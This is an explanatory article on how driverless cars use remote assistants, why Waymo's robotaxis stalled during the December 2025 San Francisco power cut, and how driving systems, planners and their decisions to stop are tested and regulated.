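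The companies all say that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a case examined by federal investigators in which a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. An ADS can reject a suggested path because a cyclist is in the way, but it is much less able to catch a wrong answer about something it could not work out for itself.

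### Delay and lost connections

Messages between a car and a remote centre take time to arrive, a delay called latency. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver would need the camera images to reach the centre and the command to travel back to the car, a round trip of 300 or 500 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 4.5 or 7.5 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

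A confirmation is much less sensitive to round-trip delay. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and most of that must be the time someone needs to look at the scene and respond. Another fifth of a second for the round trip hardly matters, as long as the ADS keeps monitoring the road and checks the answer against what has changed.

Markey's office criticises Waymo's overseas centres because of latency and because the staff there do not need an American driving licence. The second objection seems more important. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. Waymo trains them in local road rules and leaves collisions and other complex events to a team in the United States.

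A lost connection is a bigger problem than a slow one. Aurora says that if a truck gets no answer for any reason, it will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That works if the truck can still drive safely where it is, but a vehicle often calls for help because it has met something its designers did not prepare it for.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of a remote operator guiding a car through roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD). Halfway through, the radio link fails. The operator can no longer help, and the ADS has to find a safe stopping place in conditions it was not designed to drive in. Braking in a straight line is a poor substitute. When several of the same researchers earlier simulated a remotely driven car stopping this way on a city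 street, they found that a following car was likely to run into it.

A May 2026 proposal would allow remote driving and remote assistance only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote link. A separate on-board system could perform the manoeuvre. Its task would be simpler than that of the automated driving system (ADS) because it would only need to stop the car safely, not complete the trip.

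This is a better basis for safety than a map of good mobile reception, since no operator can guarantee the network. But a company could no longer use a remote operator wherever its ADS fails, and the separate system would have to interpret the same roadworks well enough to stop among them. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example and have not tested it on a vehicle.

### The San Francisco power cut

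According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. It sets staffing levels based on past requests, broken down by city and time of day, and on expected mileage. Waymo would not say how often its cars request help, and neither would the other six companies that Markey questioned.

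Two months earlier, a power cut had tested this arrangement. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic signals went dark over a large area. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

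The cars were programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car would send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, a large number of cars sent requests at once, the agents fell behind, and the cars stayed stopped until someone answered.

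Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. There were 829 cars in the area, so this must be a count of stops, nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and some other accounts reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The total works out to one long stop for every four or five dark traffic signals the cars crossed, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere.

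Fortune quotes a resident who counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two more.

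The mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo paused the service that evening, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next afternoon.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the power cut had brought down the mobile network and disconnected the cars from their remote agents. Waymo instead attributed the problem to a backlog of requests to those agents. The two causes would have looked the same to a bystander, but a second radio network would not have reduced the backlog.

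### A thousand cars and twelve agents

Waymo has not published the figures needed to reconstruct the backlog, but a hypothetical fleet shows how one can form. If the fleet has 1,000 cars and 12 remote agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, the agents can answer 1,440 requests an hour.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour. The 1,000 requests take up 69 per cent of the agents' time. If the requests arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about one and a half seconds, with agents answering more than four in five requests immediately.

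Then the power fails, and each car meets a dark signal that it wants to check every five minutes. If the cars kept driving, they would make 12,000 requests an hour, more than eight times what the agents can answer. They do not keep driving, of course, because a waiting car stands still and makes no new requests. The system settles at a point where the cars still moving ask exactly as often as the agents can answer:

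| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car, per hour of driving | 1 | 12 |
| Requests answered per hour | 1,000 | 1,440 |
| Average time to get an answer | About 32 seconds | About 37 minutes |
| Cars waiting at any moment | About 9 | About 880 |

A car in this fleet drives for five minutes and then waits at a junction for 37 minutes. Almost nine in ten cars are blocking the road, even though the agents are working faster than on any normal day.

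This would not show up in a yearly average. If such power cuts total four hours a year, they raise average demand from 1,000 requests an hour to 1,005. A manager who compared that with a capacity of 1,440 would think there was plenty to spare.

This spare capacity is enough when requests are unrelated. In a typical five-minute period the fleet makes about 83 requests, and chance moves the number up or down by about 9. The agents can handle 120, so chance alone will almost never overwhelm them. But when one event makes every car uncertain, the requests no longer average out, even in a larger fleet, because the cars all run the same software and drive up to the same dark signals.

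Answering every request during the power cut would take at least 100 agents instead of 12. With 12 agents, the company could keep about 120 cars on the road. To run more cars with the same staff, it has to reduce how often each car requests help.

### Fewer questions

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of questions. It updated its whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively".

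A calculation shows why that information is useful. Suppose that one signal in 10,000 is normally dark, and that a car's cameras wrongly report one lit signal in 1,000 as dark. On an ordinary day, a report of a dark signal is then right only about 9 per cent of the time, so it makes sense for the car to ask a person. If the car has data showing that 90 per cent of the signals in a district have lost power, the same report is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the car no longer needs to ask, even though it has no extra information about that particular signal.

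Information about power outages has to be current. If a car is still set to expect dark signals after the power returns, it could too readily treat a red light its camera missed as a dark signal.

Before asking for help, a car should also consider how long the queue is. Under the rule for declining, asking has a small downside if the answer takes half a minute and a very large one if it takes 37 minutes. A car that knew the expected wait could treat the junction as a four-way stop on its own judgement, or pull over before reaching it. Waymo told Markey that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. During the power cut, the cars may have been connected but still waiting for an answer, so they would not necessarily have looked for a place to pull over. A time limit on waiting would cover both a lost connection and a slow answer.

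At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic. In January it had also declined to give numbers or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In May it gave state officials more information about rider safety during disruptions, at their request (CPUC, 2026). The software change is probably the most valuable measure, but it deals with power cuts, whereas an earthquake could bring rubble, closed bridges and damaged phone masts at once.

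### What the critics wanted

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, made the same point about earthquakes. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many of them at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The example of the invented fleet supports this, because once demand for help exceeds capacity, each additional car on the road is likely to become another obstacle.

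Zoox already describes a milder version of this. It told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Such a limit works only if it takes effect within minutes, before the cars stop where they block one another.

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, also want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings wants backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, and Koopman wants proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Size is a reasonable trigger because several hundred stalled cars can close a district to ambulances, whereas a dozen are only a nuisance.

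In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith asks whether cars that behave like this belong at Level 4. A Level 4 car should keep driving safely or reach a minimal risk condition without help, and a car waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction has done neither. Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, and stays there until someone answers. A different label would not have helped that evening, since nobody was in the driver's seat to take over.

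Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If car A cannot move until car B does, an agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend 30 seconds on A without getting it moving. This makes the queue longer than a staff shortage alone would. A better system would find the car at the front of each jam and help it first, which requires software that treats the cars as a group.

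### California's rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, after working on them since 2024. The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, who may advise the car, set new goals for it, or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

Both need training and a valid driving licence, and both must be able to immobilise the car, follow instructions from emergency workers and bring it to a controlled stop. A foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep its centres in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks are subject to the same limits on working hours as ordinary truck drivers. Remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, although they too can misjudge what they see on a screen when tired.

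Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what the car is doing. When officials close an area, the California DMV requires companies to direct their cars out of it within two minutes. These rules address the 53-minute call and the blocked firefighters. But the 30-second limit does not cover requests from the cars, so a company could meet it during a power cut while hundreds of its cars waited for a response.

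Companies must now also report each "vehicle immobilization," in which a driverless car stops in a live lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must report how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. Most of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco would probably not qualify, because the cars eventually got their answers and drove off.

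## How is behaviour tested when conditions change?

Asking a remote agent about dark traffic signals had worked for Waymo in several small power cuts before it failed in a large one. A test result holds for the conditions of the test, so engineers change those conditions on purpose and watch what the car does. The changes fall roughly into four kinds:

| What changes | How a test varies it | What the test measures |
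|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as rain, night or a failed sensor | Adds fog or blur to images, or switches off a camera | Missed objects, and whether the uncertainty score rises |
| Road layout and rules | Trains the system in one town and tests it in another | Trips completed without a violation |
| Behaviour of other road users | Makes simulated drivers faster, denser or less willing to yield | Collisions, near misses and delay |
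| The car's own dynamics | Alters its mass, tyre grip, brakes or steering range | Stopping distance and departure from the planned path |

In real driving, several conditions can change at once. Rain, for example, blurs camera images, lengthens the stopping distance and makes other drivers slow down. Engineers can identify the cause of a failure by varying one condition at a time, but a car can pass each of these tests and still fail when the changes coincide. With four kinds of change and ten settings for each, there are 40 separate tests and 10,000 combinations.

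### Damaged images

Tests of how a network handles changes in appearance usually start with recorded images for which the right answers are known. Software degrades the images by different amounts, and engineers compare the network's accuracy before and after. RoboBEV, a benchmark by Xie, Kong and colleagues, applies eight kinds of degradation, including darkness, snow and a lost camera, at three levels of severity. DriveBench similarly tests language models that answer questions about driving.

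A common score is the share of a network's accuracy that survives the damage. Suppose two networks find these shares of the vehicles in a set of images:

| Network | Clear | Light fog | Medium fog | Heavy fog | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72% | 60% | 36% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 54% | 51% | 45% | 83% |

B keeps more of its accuracy than A, but only because it was less accurate to begin with. It finds more vehicles than A only in heavy fog. A car with A would be the better choice if it could recognise heavy fog and stop driving, but a test of perception alone cannot show whether it can.

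### Unfamiliar roads

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built an early test of how driving models behave on roads unlike those they learned from. In their benchmark, CARNOVEL, models learn from a rule-based driver in one town of the CARLA simulator. They then drive each of 27 new scenes ten times: 7 with turns at odd angles, 11 in a busy town, 4 with hills and 5 with roundabouts.

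The benchmark has a separate score for each part of the title's question:

- **Detection** is how closely the model's uncertainty tracks crashes and traffic violations, measured over windows of four seconds.
- **Recovery** is the share of manoeuvres the model completes in new scenes where models that ignore uncertainty fail.
- **Adaptation** is how much the success rate improves as an expert demonstrates what to do during the drive.

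Filos and colleagues also proposed a planner, robust imitative planning (RIP). It trains several networks, each of which estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given path. The most cautious version picks the path whose lowest rating is highest:

*path = arg max over y, of min over k, of log qₖ(y | scene)*

Here *y* is a possible path and *qₖ* is the rating from network *k*. Suppose three networks rate two ways across a roundabout:

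| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −1 | −20 | −7.3 | −20 |
| Around the island | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 |

A car that used only the first network would drive over the island. It would go around if it used the networks' average or lowest rating. Strong disagreement between the networks about the planner's chosen path serves as a warning.

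The share of trips that reached the destination without a violation varied widely:

| Method | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based imitation (LbC) | 0% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| LbC's teacher, given exact positions | 3% | 5% | 0% | 65% |
| One imitative network (DIM) | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| RIP, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| RIP, lowest rating | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

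LbC and DIM had almost solved an earlier CARLA benchmark, which tested them in a second town with no such roads. RIP did better on the new roads but still failed on most roundabouts. The teacher knew exactly where everything was, which helped it in heavy traffic but hardly at all on unfamiliar roads, so better sensors would not have fixed its problem there.

To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and measured the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement between RIP's networks gave useful warning, but the single network's rating of its path did not. To test adaptation, they had the car request a demonstration from CARLA's rule-based driver whenever the disagreement passed a threshold, and learn from it immediately. Success on the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations. However, this method can make a network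 forget what it learned earlier, and a robotaxi that retrained itself on the road would no longer be the system its engineers had tested.

The planner was also tested with a fixed library of 64 paths to choose from, which made it about 20 times faster. This version worked in familiar scenes but not in new ones. All 64 paths came from driving in the training town, so the planner could detect that its usual paths were wrong and still have no better one to choose.

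CARNOVEL's new scenes are simulated, while Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving contains 4,021 real recordings, about 12 hours, of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving. A model proposes a path and is scored on how closely it matches paths that human raters preferred. This scoring can reward sensible caution, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the vehicle had followed the proposed path.

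### Do the other cars react?

An open-loop test compares a proposed path with a recording. In a closed-loop test such as CARNOVEL, the car's actions change what it meets next, so engineers have to decide how the other cars should move.

nuPlan, a widely used closed-loop benchmark based on real recordings, offers two choices. In the first, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. In the terms used earlier, this treats every driver as beyond reach.

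Testing with replayed traffic can penalise a car for braking when it is uncertain. Suppose the ego vehicle drove at a steady 15 metres per second in the recording, with another car 20 metres behind it. In the test, the planner is unsure about something ahead and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The car behind repeats its recorded motion, so it does not slow down and hits the ego vehicle after about 3.7 seconds. A benchmark can excuse the ego vehicle for being hit from behind, but the rest of the scene no longer resembles real traffic.

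In nuPlan's second mode, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a distance from the car in front:

*acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)²]*

*g = s₀ + vT + v(v − w) / 2√(ab)*

The simulated driver is moving at speed *v*, has a desired speed of *v₀*, and is a distance *s* behind a car moving at speed *w*. The desired gap *g* depends on a minimum distance *s₀*, a time gap *T*, and comfortable rates of acceleration *a* and braking *b*. Suppose the driver is moving at 12 metres per second and has a desired speed of 15, *s₀* is 2 metres, *T* is 1.5 seconds, and *a* is 1 metre per second squared. If the ego vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same speed as the driver, the desired gap is 20 metres, and the driver brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared.

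This driver can be influenced, but much too reliably. It brakes by the same amount every time and is never distracted. In 100 merges where somebody has to slow down, a planner that always pulls in would crash 100 times in replayed traffic and never in IDM traffic. If six in ten drivers give way, as in the example of the parked truck, it would crash 40 times. A planner that waited for a clear gap would look far better in replayed traffic and needlessly slow in IDM traffic.

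A planner's score can depend on whether the simulated traffic replays recorded driving or reacts to the planner. The nuPlan benchmark combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort into a score from 0 to 100. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate recorded drivers scored 85 to 90 with replayed traffic but had difficulty adapting to reactive traffic, which is simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The paper's own planner, also called CaRL, learned by trial and error in simulation. It scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, the best of the learned planners. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored over 92 with both kinds of traffic.

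PDM-Closed extends IDM, and the other drivers in the reactive test follow much the same formula. This may inflate its score, but it also scores high with replayed traffic, which suggests that most of its success has another cause.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM drivers with drivers controlled by a neural network trained on recorded driving, and finds them more realistic and more varied. This is probably the right direction, but a network trained on recordings can overestimate how readily drivers give way, as did the prediction models that Tang and colleagues examined. A planner tested in such traffic would score better by pushing in.

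NAVSIM, which ReactDrive's developers used to test their planner, avoids much of the computation that closed-loop testing requires. The planner receives a scene once and produces a four-second path that it cannot revise, while the other cars move as they did in the recording. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2025) adds a second stage with artificial views from places the car might have reached, which tests whether it can recover from a small mistake. Scores from this two-stage test accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier open-loop method. The method is useful for comparing planners, but four seconds is too short to show whether a car that has stopped for a dark traffic signal will set off again.

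### Errors in the simulator

Differences between a simulator and real roads can give engineers false confidence if the simulator is too easy, or lead them to investigate failures that no real car would have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of these differences. About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce them, mostly by making scenes, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour.

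This is a serious weakness, because a more realistic picture does not always make a test more accurate. Suppose a simulator draws rain convincingly but gives the tyres dry-road grip. A simulated car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres. A real car on a wet road that can brake at only 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres. If the car detects deep water 33 metres ahead, it would stop in time in the simulator but drive into the water on the real road.

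Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's real computer receives simulated sensor data. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track and responds to virtual traffic, so the test includes real tyres and brakes without putting anyone in the car's path. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that more physical parts do not automatically make the evidence stronger. The real parts need to be the ones the claim depends on. In the rain example, a real computer would not have corrected the tyre grip.

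*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that five frameworks for judging simulations, including the European Commission's, assess models only one at a time. A simulated test of a car in rain may chain together separate models of the weather, camera, tyres and traffic, and small errors in each can add up or cancel out. Engineers therefore need to compare the whole chain with a real car, as well as check each model.

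### Choosing what to test

Driving on public roads exposes a car to conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but it produces few dangerous moments, so scenario-based testing creates them deliberately. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for automated driving on motorways, builds its scenarios from disturbances to perception, the actions of other traffic, and disturbances to the car's own motion. These match three of the four kinds of change above. The fourth, road layout, is part of the setting.

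The standard asks whether a collision was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Suppose a car cuts in at distance *s*, moving slower than the ego vehicle by Δ*v*. A careful driver who takes time *t* to react and then brakes at *b* can avoid it if

*s > Δv · t + Δv² / 2b*

With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, a reaction time of one second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs a gap of about 18 metres to avoid a collision by braking. An automated car should avoid a collision if the gap is 25 metres. If the gap is 12 metres, a crash shows little about how well the car drives, although the car should still brake to reduce the harm.

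This filter is important for adversarial search, in which software adjusts a scenario to make the autonomous car fail. The software might move another car slightly closer or make it brake earlier, keep the changes that reduce the safety margin, and repeat. Without the filter, the search will soon produce scenarios that no planner could handle, such as a lorry dropping from a bridge.

Most driving scenes have no single known correct path, so metamorphic tests check whether a system's output changes as it should when the input changes. Adding light rain to an image should hardly change the steering angle, and thicker fog should not make the car speed up. *DeepTest* (Tian et al., 2018) used such rules to find thousands of errors in three highly ranked steering networks. Similar rules could test a car's caution. For example, its uncertainty should not fall as mud covers a camera, and its following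 distance should not shrink when its brakes get weaker.

A driving system's test results can depend on the choice of scenarios. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) tested four systems in critical situations and compared the results with those on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking. The results differed markedly, partly because the two methods generate tests and assess risk differently. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that testers should state in advance what a test is meant to establish and what would count as success, and that others should be able to reproduce the result. Without these safeguards, a developer can choose whichever ranking looks best.

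### From failures to a crash rate

A search that finds 30 crashes has shown that the car can fail, but not how often it will. Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate the rate. Engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then count each crash for less:

*crash rate = average over simulated runs of (1 if crash, 0 if not) × p / q*

Here *p* is how likely the events in a run are on real roads, and *q* is how likely they are in the simulation. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 real encounters, and engineers make it happen once in ten simulated ones. Each crash it causes then counts as one thousandth of a crash. If 2,000 simulated encounters produce 30 of these crashes, the estimated rate is 15 per million encounters. Ordinary testing would need about two million encounters to produce 30 crashes.

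A drive contains thousands of moments at which someone could do something unusual. If the simulation alters all of them, the weights *p/q* multiply together and a few runs can dominate the average. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues dealt with this by training the surrounding vehicles only on the moments that matter for safety. These vehicles drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move when it is most revealing. The researchers tested a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, with the other vehicles added virtually, and found that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

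A test of a few hours can therefore replace years of driving. But the estimate is only as good as *p*, the model of how people ordinarily drive. If *p* assumes that dangerous cut-ins happen once in 10,000 encounters and they actually happen once in 5,000, the true crash rate from them is double the estimate, however many simulations the engineers run. The method also covers only events that the simulated drivers can produce, so engineers need another way to test how the vehicle handles an unfamiliar arrangement of cones.

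### Production cars on a closed motorway

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi published tests of 36 production cars with driver-assistance systems. On a closed stretch of motorway, the cars met six hazards, including roadworks at night and a stopped vehicle that came into view when the car in front changed lane. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, each avoiding a collision in five of the six.

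The tests used real cameras, brakes and software that customers could buy, so the failures were not caused by a simulator. The results are much less reliable for ranking the cars. If every car had the same 50 per cent chance of passing each test, about four of the 36 cars would pass at least five tests by luck. Small differences in speed or in when the leading car moves away could also decide whether a car passes. A better ranking would require repeating each test many times under the same conditions.

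A collision when the driver deliberately doesn't step in shows what can happen when someone trusts the system too much, but it doesn't show that the system broke its specification, because these were Level 2 systems. It would also be useful to record when each car warned its driver, because a car that cannot handle roadworks but gives eight seconds' notice is much safer than one that gives none.

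### How to score a decision to stop

Most of these benchmarks have no good way to score a car that declines to continue. In CARNOVEL, a car would fail if it recognised an unfamiliar roundabout and stopped safely before entering, because it would not reach its destination. The CARLA Leaderboard has long multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Under that formula, a car that stops safely halfway scores 50, while one that hits another car and then finishes the route scores 60.

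A fairer score would separate three things:

- A **missed decline** is a case in which the car carried on when it should have declined.
- A **needless decline** is a case in which it declined when carrying on would have been better.
- The **quality of the stop** covers where the car stopped, how much warning it gave, how long it stayed and whom it blocked.

Suppose four cars each face 10,000 situations, 20 of which will cause a crash if the car keeps driving. A crash carries a penalty of 1,000 units, a stop at the kerb 1 and a stop in a traffic lane 50. Two of the cars use the same detector, which catches 18 of the 20 dangers and raises 90 false alarms.

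| Car | Completed | Crashes | Missed declines | Needless declines | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 99.8% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Always stops at the kerb | 0% | 0 | 0 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Uses the detector, stops at the kerb | 98.9% | 2 | 2 | 90 | 2,108 |
| Uses the detector, stops in the lane | 98.9% | 2 | 2 | 90 | 7,400 |

Scoring cars only on progress puts the most dangerous one first, while counting only crashes favours the one that never moves. Neither measure distinguishes the last two cars, although one does more than three times as much harm as the other. The detector has a low false-alarm rate, but 83 per cent of the stops it triggers are unnecessary.

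Judging whether the car should have declined to act is harder than counting crashes. In a simulator, engineers can rerun the situation many times with the car forced to carry on, then compare the average outcome with the outcome of stopping. They should also judge the car by what its sensors could have detected, since a car that stops for what looks like deep water chose reasonably even if the water turns out to be shallow.

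A test has to continue after the car stops. The Cruise car in San Francisco stopped after hitting the pedestrian, then did further harm when it started moving again. A test that ended at the first stop would have missed the further harm. Testers also need to simulate long stops across a fleet, with hundreds of cars sharing the same few remote agents.

If a vehicle detects 18 of 20 dangers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. A good benchmark therefore needs many more dangerous situations than occur in ordinary driving, plus enough harmless ones to reveal needless stops. Its designers can then weight the results by how often each kind of situation occurs.

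### Testing under UN Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185, the draft rules for driverless vehicles, leaves most of these choices to the manufacturer. According to minutes included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the parallel global regulation set no objective numerical requirements for performance.

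Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main testing provisions. The manufacturer must:

- explain how it identifies and generates scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures;
- include scenarios in which the automated driving system (ADS) needs to begin a fallback;
- set metrics and targets for reasonable coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries;
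- show that simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case.

The second requirement is especially welcome because it makes declining to act part of what a company has to test. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that miles driven are not evidence. That goes further than the provisions it quotes, which treat real-world testing as one of the three sources.

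The usefulness of a coverage figure depends on what is counted. Suppose an ODD has five attributes, such as rain and speed, with four levels each, giving 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of levels, so a company could truthfully report 100 per cent coverage of pairs while leaving 1,008 combinations untried. If a car fails only when it is dark, wet and busy at once, those 16 tests may well miss the failure.

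Simulation can supply much of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible and explains their limits. Authorities can also run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would clarify that these tests may be virtual, and may take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Testing outside the ODD is the most direct way to check whether a car declines to drive when it should. SAE has proposed letting authorities ask for evidence on scenarios the manufacturer left out, which would make it harder for a company to test only what its car does well.

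Under proposed guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, if the authority's test suggests that a car breaks the rules, the manufacturer would run the same test. If the manufacturer got the same result, it would have to find a remedy. Otherwise, the two sides would discuss the difference. This process could miss rare failures. A car that fails one run in 20 has a 60 per cent chance of passing ten reruns in a row, so the two sides should compare failure rates over many runs. Japan has raised a related concern that the behaviour of cars using a single AI model for the whole driving task can be difficult to reproduce.

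In its comments on the draft global regulation, Consumer Reports (2026) wants independent experts to check safety cases so that they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also objects that the required standard, a competent and careful human driver, means little until someone defines how to measure it. Both criticisms seem fair, because a company that picks its own scenarios, metrics and targets has an interest in picking ones it can meet, even if it acts in good faith.

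Regulators are still working out the details of the rules. In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission presented possible indicators for monitoring cars in service, tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front was the better of two indicators at telling crashes from normal driving. Given one random recording of each, it would identify the crash about 88 per cent of the time. But it would rate a robotaxi that had stopped needlessly in an empty lane as safe, because the robotaxi would have plenty of room in front of it.

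Consumer Reports asks for data that would fill part of that gap. It wants crash reports to state whether the ADS was outside its ODD, whether it had begun a fallback and whether a remote assistant was involved, along with the number of miles driven. This would help regulators find cases where a vehicle should have declined to act but didn't. To count the times a vehicle declined needlessly, they would also need reports of stops that did not end in a crash.
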